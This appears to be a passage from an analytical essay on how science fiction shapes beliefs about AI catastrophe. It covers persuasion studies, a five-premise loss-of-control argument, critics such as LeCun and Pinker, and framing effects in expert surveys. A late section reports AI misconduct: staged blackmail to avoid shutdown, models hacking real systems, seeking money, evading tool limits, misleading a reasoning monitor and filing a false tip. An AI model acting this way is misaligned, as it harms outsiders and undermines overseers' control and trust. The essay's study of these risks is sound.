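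Stories can also change beliefs that they never state. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied how this depends on transportation, their term for being absorbed in a story. They gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They labeled it a short story from a fiction magazine for some students and a newspaper report for others. The students then estimated how often stabbing deaths happened in the United States and at malls in Ohio. On an index combining the two answers, the more absorbed readers scored 11.35 and the less absorbed readers 10.26, where a higher score meant they thought violence was more common. The labels made no significant difference to these scores.

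That difference is small, and the experiment didn't assign anyone to be absorbed, so people who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 people and found that beliefs measured five to nine weeks earlier did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people, they used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs were less consistent with the story. They also asked 69 students to circle anything in the murder story that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average and the others between 10 and 11, which suggests that absorbed readers are less critical.

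The fiction label's small effect fits earlier work that Green and Brock cite. Gerrig and Prentice found in 1991 that readers seemed to absorb false assertions from a story, such as that mental illness is contagious, into their beliefs about the real world. Later studies, including Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), confirmed that fiction can change beliefs. In the experiment with 69 students, however, those who correctly remembered reading a "newspaper report" agreed more with the story on two of the four measures of belief than those who correctly remembered reading fiction. The murder story was also realistic, and in fact true, so it is weak evidence about stories set in the future.

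Some fiction seems not to persuade people. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed 37 people an episode of *The X-Files* about secret elites, hidden aliens and murdered witnesses, then asked whether they believed in similar conspiracies. A control group of 41 answered the same questions before watching. Those who had already seen the episode did not report more belief than the control group. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, but a second study with 166 people found no increase either, and the combined results strongly favoured there being no increase.

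Perhaps people absorb incidental facts more easily than claims they recognise as controversial. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased viewers' support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for it. The researchers thought this was because gay marriage was already a prominent public issue. If that is right, one more film about a rogue AI may do little to change the minds of experts who have been arguing about AI catastrophe for years. Such a film might have had more influence when they first heard of the idea.

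### Why the error can go either way

A vivid story raises an estimate when someone gives its particular scenario more probability than the evidence supports. This happens through the conjunction fallacy, or when someone starts from a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity and adjusts too little.

The same film can also lower the estimate for a broader claim that resembles it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that people lose control of AI by some route, including a 0.1% chance that they lose it through defeat by robot armies. If this person learns that robot armies are impossible, the 5% should fall to about 4.9%. Someone who has only pictured the danger as robot armies may instead lower the estimate to nearly zero, wrongly dismissing all the other routes as well.

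Fiction can also draw attention away from dangers that make poor stories. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was protecting specific targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities similarly said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories about how advanced AI might cause harm, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there. Those books are nonfiction, so a preference for good stories can distort a debate even when nobody cites fiction.

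Detailed reassurances can also mislead people. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who dismisses the danger of a war fought with nanotechnology because they expect a UN commission to develop the technology first, keep it from spreading until someone has built a shield, and maintain this arrangement indefinitely. Each detail makes the story easier to believe but is also something that could fail. If safety depends on seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several dangers will. Because human extinction could happen in many ways, this tendency would make people underestimate its probability.

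### Experiments on killer robots and AI headlines

The most direct evidence on science fiction and AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results in Good Authority. They varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of popular films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before being asked about the weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards.

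Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "Killer Robots". However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and their opposition was even stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted viewers.

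Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition to the weapons comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Their results count against the idea that a phrase like "killer robots" can frighten the public into opposing a technology. They are weaker evidence about the influence of a lifetime of films, because nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, and those who watch a lot of it may differ from others in many ways. Young and Carpenter also note that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them. An average effect near zero could also result from opposite reactions, if a reminder of *The Terminator* makes some people more afraid and others more dismissive. And someone can oppose a weapon on moral grounds without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

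A much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), used news headlines instead of fiction. It included three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, using headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society or its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about existential risks, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. So a dramatic story about AI does not automatically make people less concerned about less dramatic dangers. However, headlines are much shorter than films, and the study measured how concerned people were about the risks, not how likely they thought the risks were.

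No published study appears to have tested whether fiction changes AI experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The evidence comes from studies of students, members of the public and, for the conjunction fallacy, forecasters of Cold War politics. Fiction could be affecting the experts too, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is, and it gives no basis for correcting anyone's estimate up or down.

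Such a test would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people for their views on AI, gave them a packet to read and then asked again. One packet consisted of articles about severe, large-scale risks. A similar study could ask AI researchers how likely they think a precisely defined catastrophe is, before and after they watch a scene from a film, with a control group that watches something unrelated. Young and Carpenter's method would be even easier, since it only requires asking half the experts about films before they give their estimates. Either study should check whether the estimates spread out as well as whether the average moves, because fiction might raise some and lower others.

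### Fiction as a source of hypotheses

Science fiction can still help people think about the future. The research framework *Memory of Fictional Information* describes fiction as a safe way to explore real ideas and social issues. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, go further and argue for experiments on how people would behave with technologies that don't exist yet. They think researchers have neglected this approach because of serious threats to its validity. To address these threats, they discuss limiting the kinds of technology studied and using immersive methods. The evidence in such an experiment comes from how participants behave with the imagined technology.

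Fiction is safe to use in forecasting when it suggests dangers that nobody had considered and people then judge them on evidence from outside the fiction. Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of people failing to do this. When someone mentions connecting brains to computers, people think of the Borg, the uncompassionate cyborgs of *Star Trek*, and ask whether the future will contain them. A better question is what reason there is to think that such a connection would make people less kind. Studies of patients with brain implants might answer that question, and the answer would not depend on *Star Trek*.

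Yudkowsky would probably still object that the novel determined which possibility gets examined. He thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations is that people stop using their own. This is a good reason to look for possibilities elsewhere too, such as in engineering failures and past cases where institutions lost control of something. It also helps to remove the story's details before estimating anything. "AI systems take control of the world's armies" is more probable than the plot of any particular film in which they do, and it is the claim a forecaster needs evidence for.

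## Telling objections to science-fiction tropes from objections to the argument

Removing a story's details helps in assessing objections as well as forecasts. When critics call AI catastrophe "science fiction", some mean that a film is far-fetched, which is true but has no bearing on the risk. Others mean that a step in the argument for the risk is false. It is hard to tell which they mean without writing out the argument.

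### The argument and the tropes it does not need

The argument that people could lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, has five premises:

1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at most of the skills that give humans power, such as research and persuasion.
2. These systems pursue goals, meaning that they choose actions that bring some result closer and try something else when they meet an obstacle.
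3. Some of their goals conflict with human interests.
4. Many goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because a system with more resources that keeps running can usually achieve more of whatever it aims at.
5. Human safeguards fail, so people don't notice the problem in time or can't stop it.

If all five premises are true and the conflict is serious enough, people lose control of their future. Specialists call the fourth premise instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't cover people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, so a critic could reject the argument and still worry about AI-designed diseases.

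The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that uses up all the material on the planet because its only goal is to make paperclips. As Butterick summarises the point in *Domination*, such a system could consume the planet without any "evil sentience". The destruction would be a side effect of pursuing its goal.

A trope is a stock element of fiction, such as the machine that wakes up and hates its makers. Five tropes come up constantly in discussions of AI risk, and the argument needs none of them:

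| Trope | What the argument needs instead |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Behaviour that steers towards a result, whether or not the system feels anything (premise 2) |
| Hatred of people | A goal that harms people who are in the way (premise 3) |
| Humanoid robots | Some means of affecting the world, such as software, money or people who follow instructions (premise 1) |
| A sudden awakening | Enough capability, whether it arrives overnight or over twenty years (premise 1) |
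| A lone machine | Safeguards that fail, against one system or against many (premise 5) |

Some people who worry about AI expect a very fast rise in capability. Such a rise would make it harder for safeguards to keep up, but the argument also works with a slow one.

### A procedure for sorting objections

To sort an objection, someone can take these steps:

1. Write the objection down in the critic's own words.
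2. Cross out every trope it mentions. If the sentence no longer makes sense, put neutral words in the gap, so that "robots won't rise up" becomes "AI systems won't act against people".
3. Ask which of the five premises the remaining words deny, and what reason they give.

If the remaining words don't contradict any premise of the argument, the critic has objected to a trope. Step 2 uses neutral words to be fair to critics, who often mention films because their audience knows them. Crossing out the film shouldn't delete the argument attached to it. The procedure only identifies what an objection is about. An objection that contradicts a premise can still be wrong, and a critic who attacks a trope in one sentence may have a good argument in the next.

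A sentence by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fails the test. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". If "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" is replaced with "catastrophic risk", the sentence could still be true even if all five premises were. The best case for it is that AI already harms people and attention is limited. The sentence is the essay's subtitle, so Marcus had no room to argue for it there. His title does better, because someone who denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030 must think at least one premise won't be true by then.

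Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. These effects would be good reasons to talk about AI differently, but not to lower an estimate of the risk.

### Objections that reach a premise

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has objected to AI catastrophe for at least ten years. Some of his objections concern the influence of science fiction, and others concern the argument itself. In 2023 he called fears of extinction "preposterous" and said films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to expect a threat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). His point about films concerns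 where the fear came from. Fiction may well have that effect on some people, but a belief picked up from a bad source can still be true. In the same interview LeCun said intelligent machines would have no reason even to try to compete with humans, which contradicts premise 4.

In 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. The article mentions Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator*, and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but its argument can be stated without them. LeCun and Zador argue that humans want to dominate because evolution gave them that drive, and that AI systems didn't evolve. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They cite orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals and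 live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine must want power because clever people do. But Zador and LeCun are arguing about instincts, while premise 4 concerns reasons. A delivery driver stops for petrol without any instinct for petrol, because the van can't finish the round without it. Likewise, a system could avoid shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. To deny premise 4, a critic would have to say why this won't happen. One possible answer is that developers can train systems to accept shutdown as part of their goals. Zador and LeCun come close to this answer when they write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but that assumes developers can reliably set the goals they intend.

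The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point about motivation in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from his 2018 book. He compared the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and seize our cattle. His next objection, to the paperclip story and others like it, clearly passes the test. He called these scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". They also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction.

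Two objections remain once the paperclips and the all-powerful machine are set aside. The first, against premise 5, is that people test technology before they rely on it, so safeguards will hold. The second, against premise 3, is that a very capable system will understand what people mean, so its goals won't conflict with theirs through a misunderstanding. Pinker's example of a misunderstanding is a robot that hears "Kill the light" and shoots it, and he was right that a capable system would understand the instruction.

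However, his point about motivation weakens his point about understanding. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a system could understand exactly what people want and still aim at something else. Understanding makes a system safe only if training also makes it act on what it understands. The claim about testing avoids this problem, but it depends on whether tests reveal how a system will behave once people rely on it.

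Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip for itself and then has to get it manufactured. That takes factories, energy and materials from around the world. If we set aside the story of a machine that becomes all-powerful in an instant, the remaining argument is that physical limits would slow a system down. This doesn't deny premise 1, but it makes premise 5 less likely, because people would have more time to notice and respond.

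LeCun has also attacked premise 5. In a 2016 Facebook post, which he tagged as not really serious, he wrote that a "Terminator style" takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared such a system to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the post. LeCun is arguing that several safeguards would have to fail together and that competent engineers wouldn't let them, an objection that doesn't depend on *The Terminator*.

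Ten years later, LeCun said that some leading engineers were not competent in this respect. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blamed this and similar incidents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If a catastrophe requires careless engineers, evidence that the leading labs are careless should raise one's estimate of its likelihood. LeCun could answer that a catastrophe would take many mistakes, not just a leaky sandbox, and that companies will learn from the small failures.

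LeCun repeated the objection in Seoul that October, this time bringing in more science-fiction tropes. Park (2026), in iNews24's *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is only science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Few people on either side think current AI is that smart, and premise 1 concerns systems that don't exist yet. He also said that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge. This mainly rejects the trope of a sudden awakening, though gradual progress would also give people time to correct mistakes. Finally, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if the right safety standards are in place, but the two sides disagree about whether they will be.

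In an interview published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, mixed objections to tropes with objections to premises. Asked about his view that superintelligence is an absurd concept, he replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He then mocked people who looked at the Hugging Face hack and saw self-aware agents trying to destroy humans. Without the self-awareness and the wish to destroy, his mockery contains no objection to a premise of the argument.

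But Jordan also said that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns about extinction, thinks scientists understand how the brain works and can copy it in silicon. In this account, many copies could then pool what they learn, and their ability would grow exponentially into superintelligence. Jordan said, "None of the steps in this argument is credible." That denies premise 1, or at least one route to it, since companies might build very capable systems without understanding the brain. He also blamed the hack on bad engineering, saying chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. This is LeCun's objection to premise 5, and it has the same weakness. Jordan's remarks about naive 25-year-olds with stock options are about the people who make the argument and don't deny any premise.

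### When "science fiction" means "no observations"

"There is no evidence" is a good objection to the argument, even though it denies no particular premise. For a survey by Severin Field, an AI expert read a text on the dangers of AI and wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." If we ignore the complaint about drama, the claim that there is no evidence remains. The expert might accept that each premise is possible and still deny that anyone has good grounds for believing all five.

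It is reasonable to object to any long chain of reasoning on the grounds that every premise must hold. Someone who gives the first of five premises an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. Sceptical forecasters often distrust arguments with many steps for this reason.

The procedure therefore needs another question for objections that seem to deny nothing: does the critic say the premises lack evidence? If so, only observations can answer the complaint, not more reasoning.

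### What people had observed by late 2026

Some of the earliest evidence on premise 4 came from staged tests. In 2025 tests described by the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. In one run, the model read emails suggesting it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of runs in some scenarios, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment found similar behaviour in staged tests but no evidence of it in real use at that time.

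According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later said it believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is right, the model may have been imitating a trope, whereas premise 4 is that a system avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Imitated blackmail would still be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that goals themselves produce such behaviour. Anthropic says newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

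By late 2026 there was also evidence from real systems. Anthropic's alignment assessment of 9 September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

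In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

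This is a partial example of several premises. The model pursued a goal through a long series of obstacles, in runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours (premise 2). It harmed outsiders (premise 3). It looked for money as a means to an end, although its task had nothing to do with money (premise 4). Safeguards failed in more than one place (premise 5). Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When the company later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that everything was a simulation.

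In July Anthropic had explained the incidents much as LeCun did, calling them closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a task.

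Further reports followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a browsing tool's limits. Anthropic said these actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The task alone explains the false tip, without any ill will towards the victims' families.

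Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discussed tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This time the testers had connected it to the internet on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain its access.

None of this comes close to a takeover. In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The models had been instructed to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. One model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually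 continued when researchers reran the episode.

LeCun was partly right that such agents do what people ask. People set the goal and didn't specify which systems were off limits. But nobody asked for malicious software on strangers' computers, and the argument predicts this kind of harm from a goal that people chose. The incidents are weakest as evidence for premise 1, because they show skilled hacking by a system that people could still switch off, not whether people could switch off a much more capable one.

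### Is the risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who worry about AI also reject the comparison with fiction. *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article in The Conversation, said the risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator, because that character lacks extreme intelligence. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper said science fiction had damaged work on AI risk because people picture robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and find the whole idea ridiculous.

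A pseudonymous writer called skluug replied in 2022 that such denials are misleading, because the risk resembles the film in the respects that matter. When Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, it fights back because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them. HAL turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Zador and LeCun, who find the fear baseless, also describe HAL as acting to preserve itself. People who complain about hateful machines may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI calls humanity a plague.

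The lists above support skluug's reading. The Skynet story contains all five premises, since Skynet is very intelligent, pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and resists shutdown, and people have already taken human decisions out of strategic defence. But it also contains four of the five tropes, since Skynet is a lone machine that becomes self-aware at a precise minute and sends out humanoid robots. The only trope missing is hatred, the one Piper complained about.

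Viewers may not remember the premises, though. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who has seen the films dozens of times, agrees with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that they are a good way to start a discussion of AI risk, but he admits that most people remember Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights. To them, "it's like *The Terminator*" may suggest only the parts of the films that the argument doesn't need.

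Skluug concedes that time travel is absurd, that the war in *The Terminator* is implausibly even, and that many specialists expect other routes to catastrophe. But skluug suspects that people reject the comparison between AI risk and the film mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and thinks they should ask whether it is true instead. Rejecting it can also backfire, because someone who says the risk is nothing like the film and then describes machines exterminating humanity will sound confused or evasive.

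Skluug's argument is a good reason not to deny that AI risk resembles science fiction, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the risk. Skluug writes that people tell these stories because AI might really turn on humanity, but the stories are older than any capable machine, so they aren't evidence of how capable machines behave. The press still uses the comparison, as in Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026). Anyone asking experts for a credence would do better to state the premises and leave out both the comparison and the denial.

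### Do sceptics know the argument?

If sceptics had only met the film version of the argument, their low estimates would say little about the premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well AI experts know the ideas behind the argument. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111, of whom 87 reached the final third of the survey. Field drew the survey's statements from interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments for existential risk, so several of them match a premise closely:

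| Statement | Premise | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1 | 42% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 1 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2 | 37% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 4 | 51% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 5 | 35% |

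AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Many of the experts rejected a premise of the argument, so their scepticism can't be only a reaction to films. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Most of the experts didn't know the specialist terms. About instrumental convergence, 63% knew nothing or only the name, and just 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Experts who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and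 agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and that cartoonish public versions of the concerns may be partly to blame. But the influence could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risk, could also account for much of the weak correlation between familiarity and concern. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be eight people, since the published occupation percentages match whole numbers of people only if 86 answered that question. Most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in. Experts who were especially interested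 in AI safety may also have been more likely to respond.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the experts expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the phrase "instrumental convergence". The more worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

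Field's survey also included an experiment that bears more directly on the cause of scepticism. Participants rated the statements before and after reading a randomly assigned text. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about technology. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's excerpt should have reduced it. But the reading took less than five minutes, and the 87 participants were split between four texts, so each group had only about 22 people, too few to detect anything but a large change.

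## Changing the wording of the question

Field's experiment varied what experts read before they answered. Researchers can also vary the question itself, which takes so little time that they can do it with thousands of experts. A framing-variation test gives randomly chosen groups different versions of one question and compares their answers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their question about a disease expected to kill 600 people. The AI Impacts survey includes several such tests on AI researchers. When the wording changed, the researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people shifted by decades, but their estimates of the chance of extinction hardly moved.

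### How the test works

The tester first chooses a change that should make no difference to a careful reader. In December 2026, "by the end of 2046" and "within the next 20 years" set almost the same deadline, so they should get almost the same probability. It is best to write down why the change shouldn't matter before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to think of a way the two versions differed in meaning. Other changes may move the answers, but should do so in only one direction. Adding "through an engineered virus" to a question about extinction makes the event more specific, so the answers may fall but should not rise.

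The tester then randomly assigns each person one version, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including how much they know and how many films they have seen. If the same people saw both versions, many would notice the similarity and repeat their first answer.

The tester should compare the whole distributions of answers as well as the medians. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers, or stay at 5% when many do. It helps to count how many people in each group gave at least 10%. The groups also have to be large. If the true shares of people who would answer at least 10% are 41% with one wording and 47% with the other, the tester needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

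The last step is to measure the size of the shift. Percentage points are the obvious unit, but they hide changes among small probabilities. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), keep those changes visible. If one version gets the answer a and the other gets b, the shift in log-odds is

ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

For 5% and 10%, the log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so the shift is about 0.75. Other pairs of answers show how the two measures differ:

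| Change in the answer | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 50% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.01% to 5% | 4.99 | 6.27 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

A shift in log-odds can also be compared with the effect of evidence. Someone who moves from 5% to 10% has changed their odds from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.1. Evidence should cause that shift if it is 2.1 times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. A new wording that causes the same shift has changed the answer as much as that evidence should, but without providing any evidence. Log-odds are infinite for answers of 0% or 100%, so testers usually compare the groups' medians.

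### All tasks or all occupations

In October 2023 the AI Impacts team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes this survey and an earlier one from 2022. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Some of the 2023 forecasts now look wrong, most visibly in mathematics, but that doesn't invalidate a comparison between two random groups who answered in the same month.

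One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, not what companies adopt. The averaged forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

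The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, so this 69-year gap was not a fluke of one sample. The dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164.

The AI Impacts team got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the answers themselves. When the question asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. The difference is 28 percentage points, or about 3.0 in log-odds, which is four times the shift from 5% to 10%. Evidence would have to favour one side by a factor of 21 to justify a difference that large.

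It is unclear whether this is a framing effect. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why it is so much later, and they point to two other differences between the questions.

Only the tasks question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a ban on AI research could reasonably give a later date without that assumption, but this difference in wording can't explain much of the gap. Someone who gives a 30% chance of automating all tasks within 20 years if nothing disrupts science would have to think a major disruption at least 93% likely to give 2% without the assumption, and hardly any AI researcher can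 believe that.

The other difference, the questions that came first, is a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they expected to be among the last to go, most often one in computing or mathematics. These questions would have made them think about the hardest cases. Those cases matter just as much to a forecast about every task, so if this explains the gap, the people who answered about tasks may have overlooked them. Even then, 2116 would not necessarily be the better date, since spending several minutes on difficult jobs could also make people's forecasts too late.

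People may also have understood the questions differently. An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. Someone might also think that a surgeon's job includes taking responsibility for the patient, which isn't obviously a task.

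The comparison therefore changes at least three things at once: the noun, the assumption and the preceding questions. It shows that these changes together affect the answers, but not which ones are responsible. Testing every combination of the three would take eight groups. With 2,778 people, each group would have almost 350, enough to find the source of a gap this large.

Most readers see only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the tasks result, one gave both, and none gave only the occupations result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the tasks result, 2047, among its key findings, although it also warns that alternative framings produce substantially different results. A reader who knows only that date will think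 AI researchers expect full automation much sooner than the occupations result suggests.

Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. However, it averages over a disagreement that the questionnaire may have created. Adamczewski acknowledges that experts' opinions look so widely spread partly because they are so sensitive to framing.

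### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Another test in the same survey is much cleaner. Half of the respondents received fixed years and gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Both halves were describing how the probability changes over time, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when given 20 years and "20 years" when given 50%.

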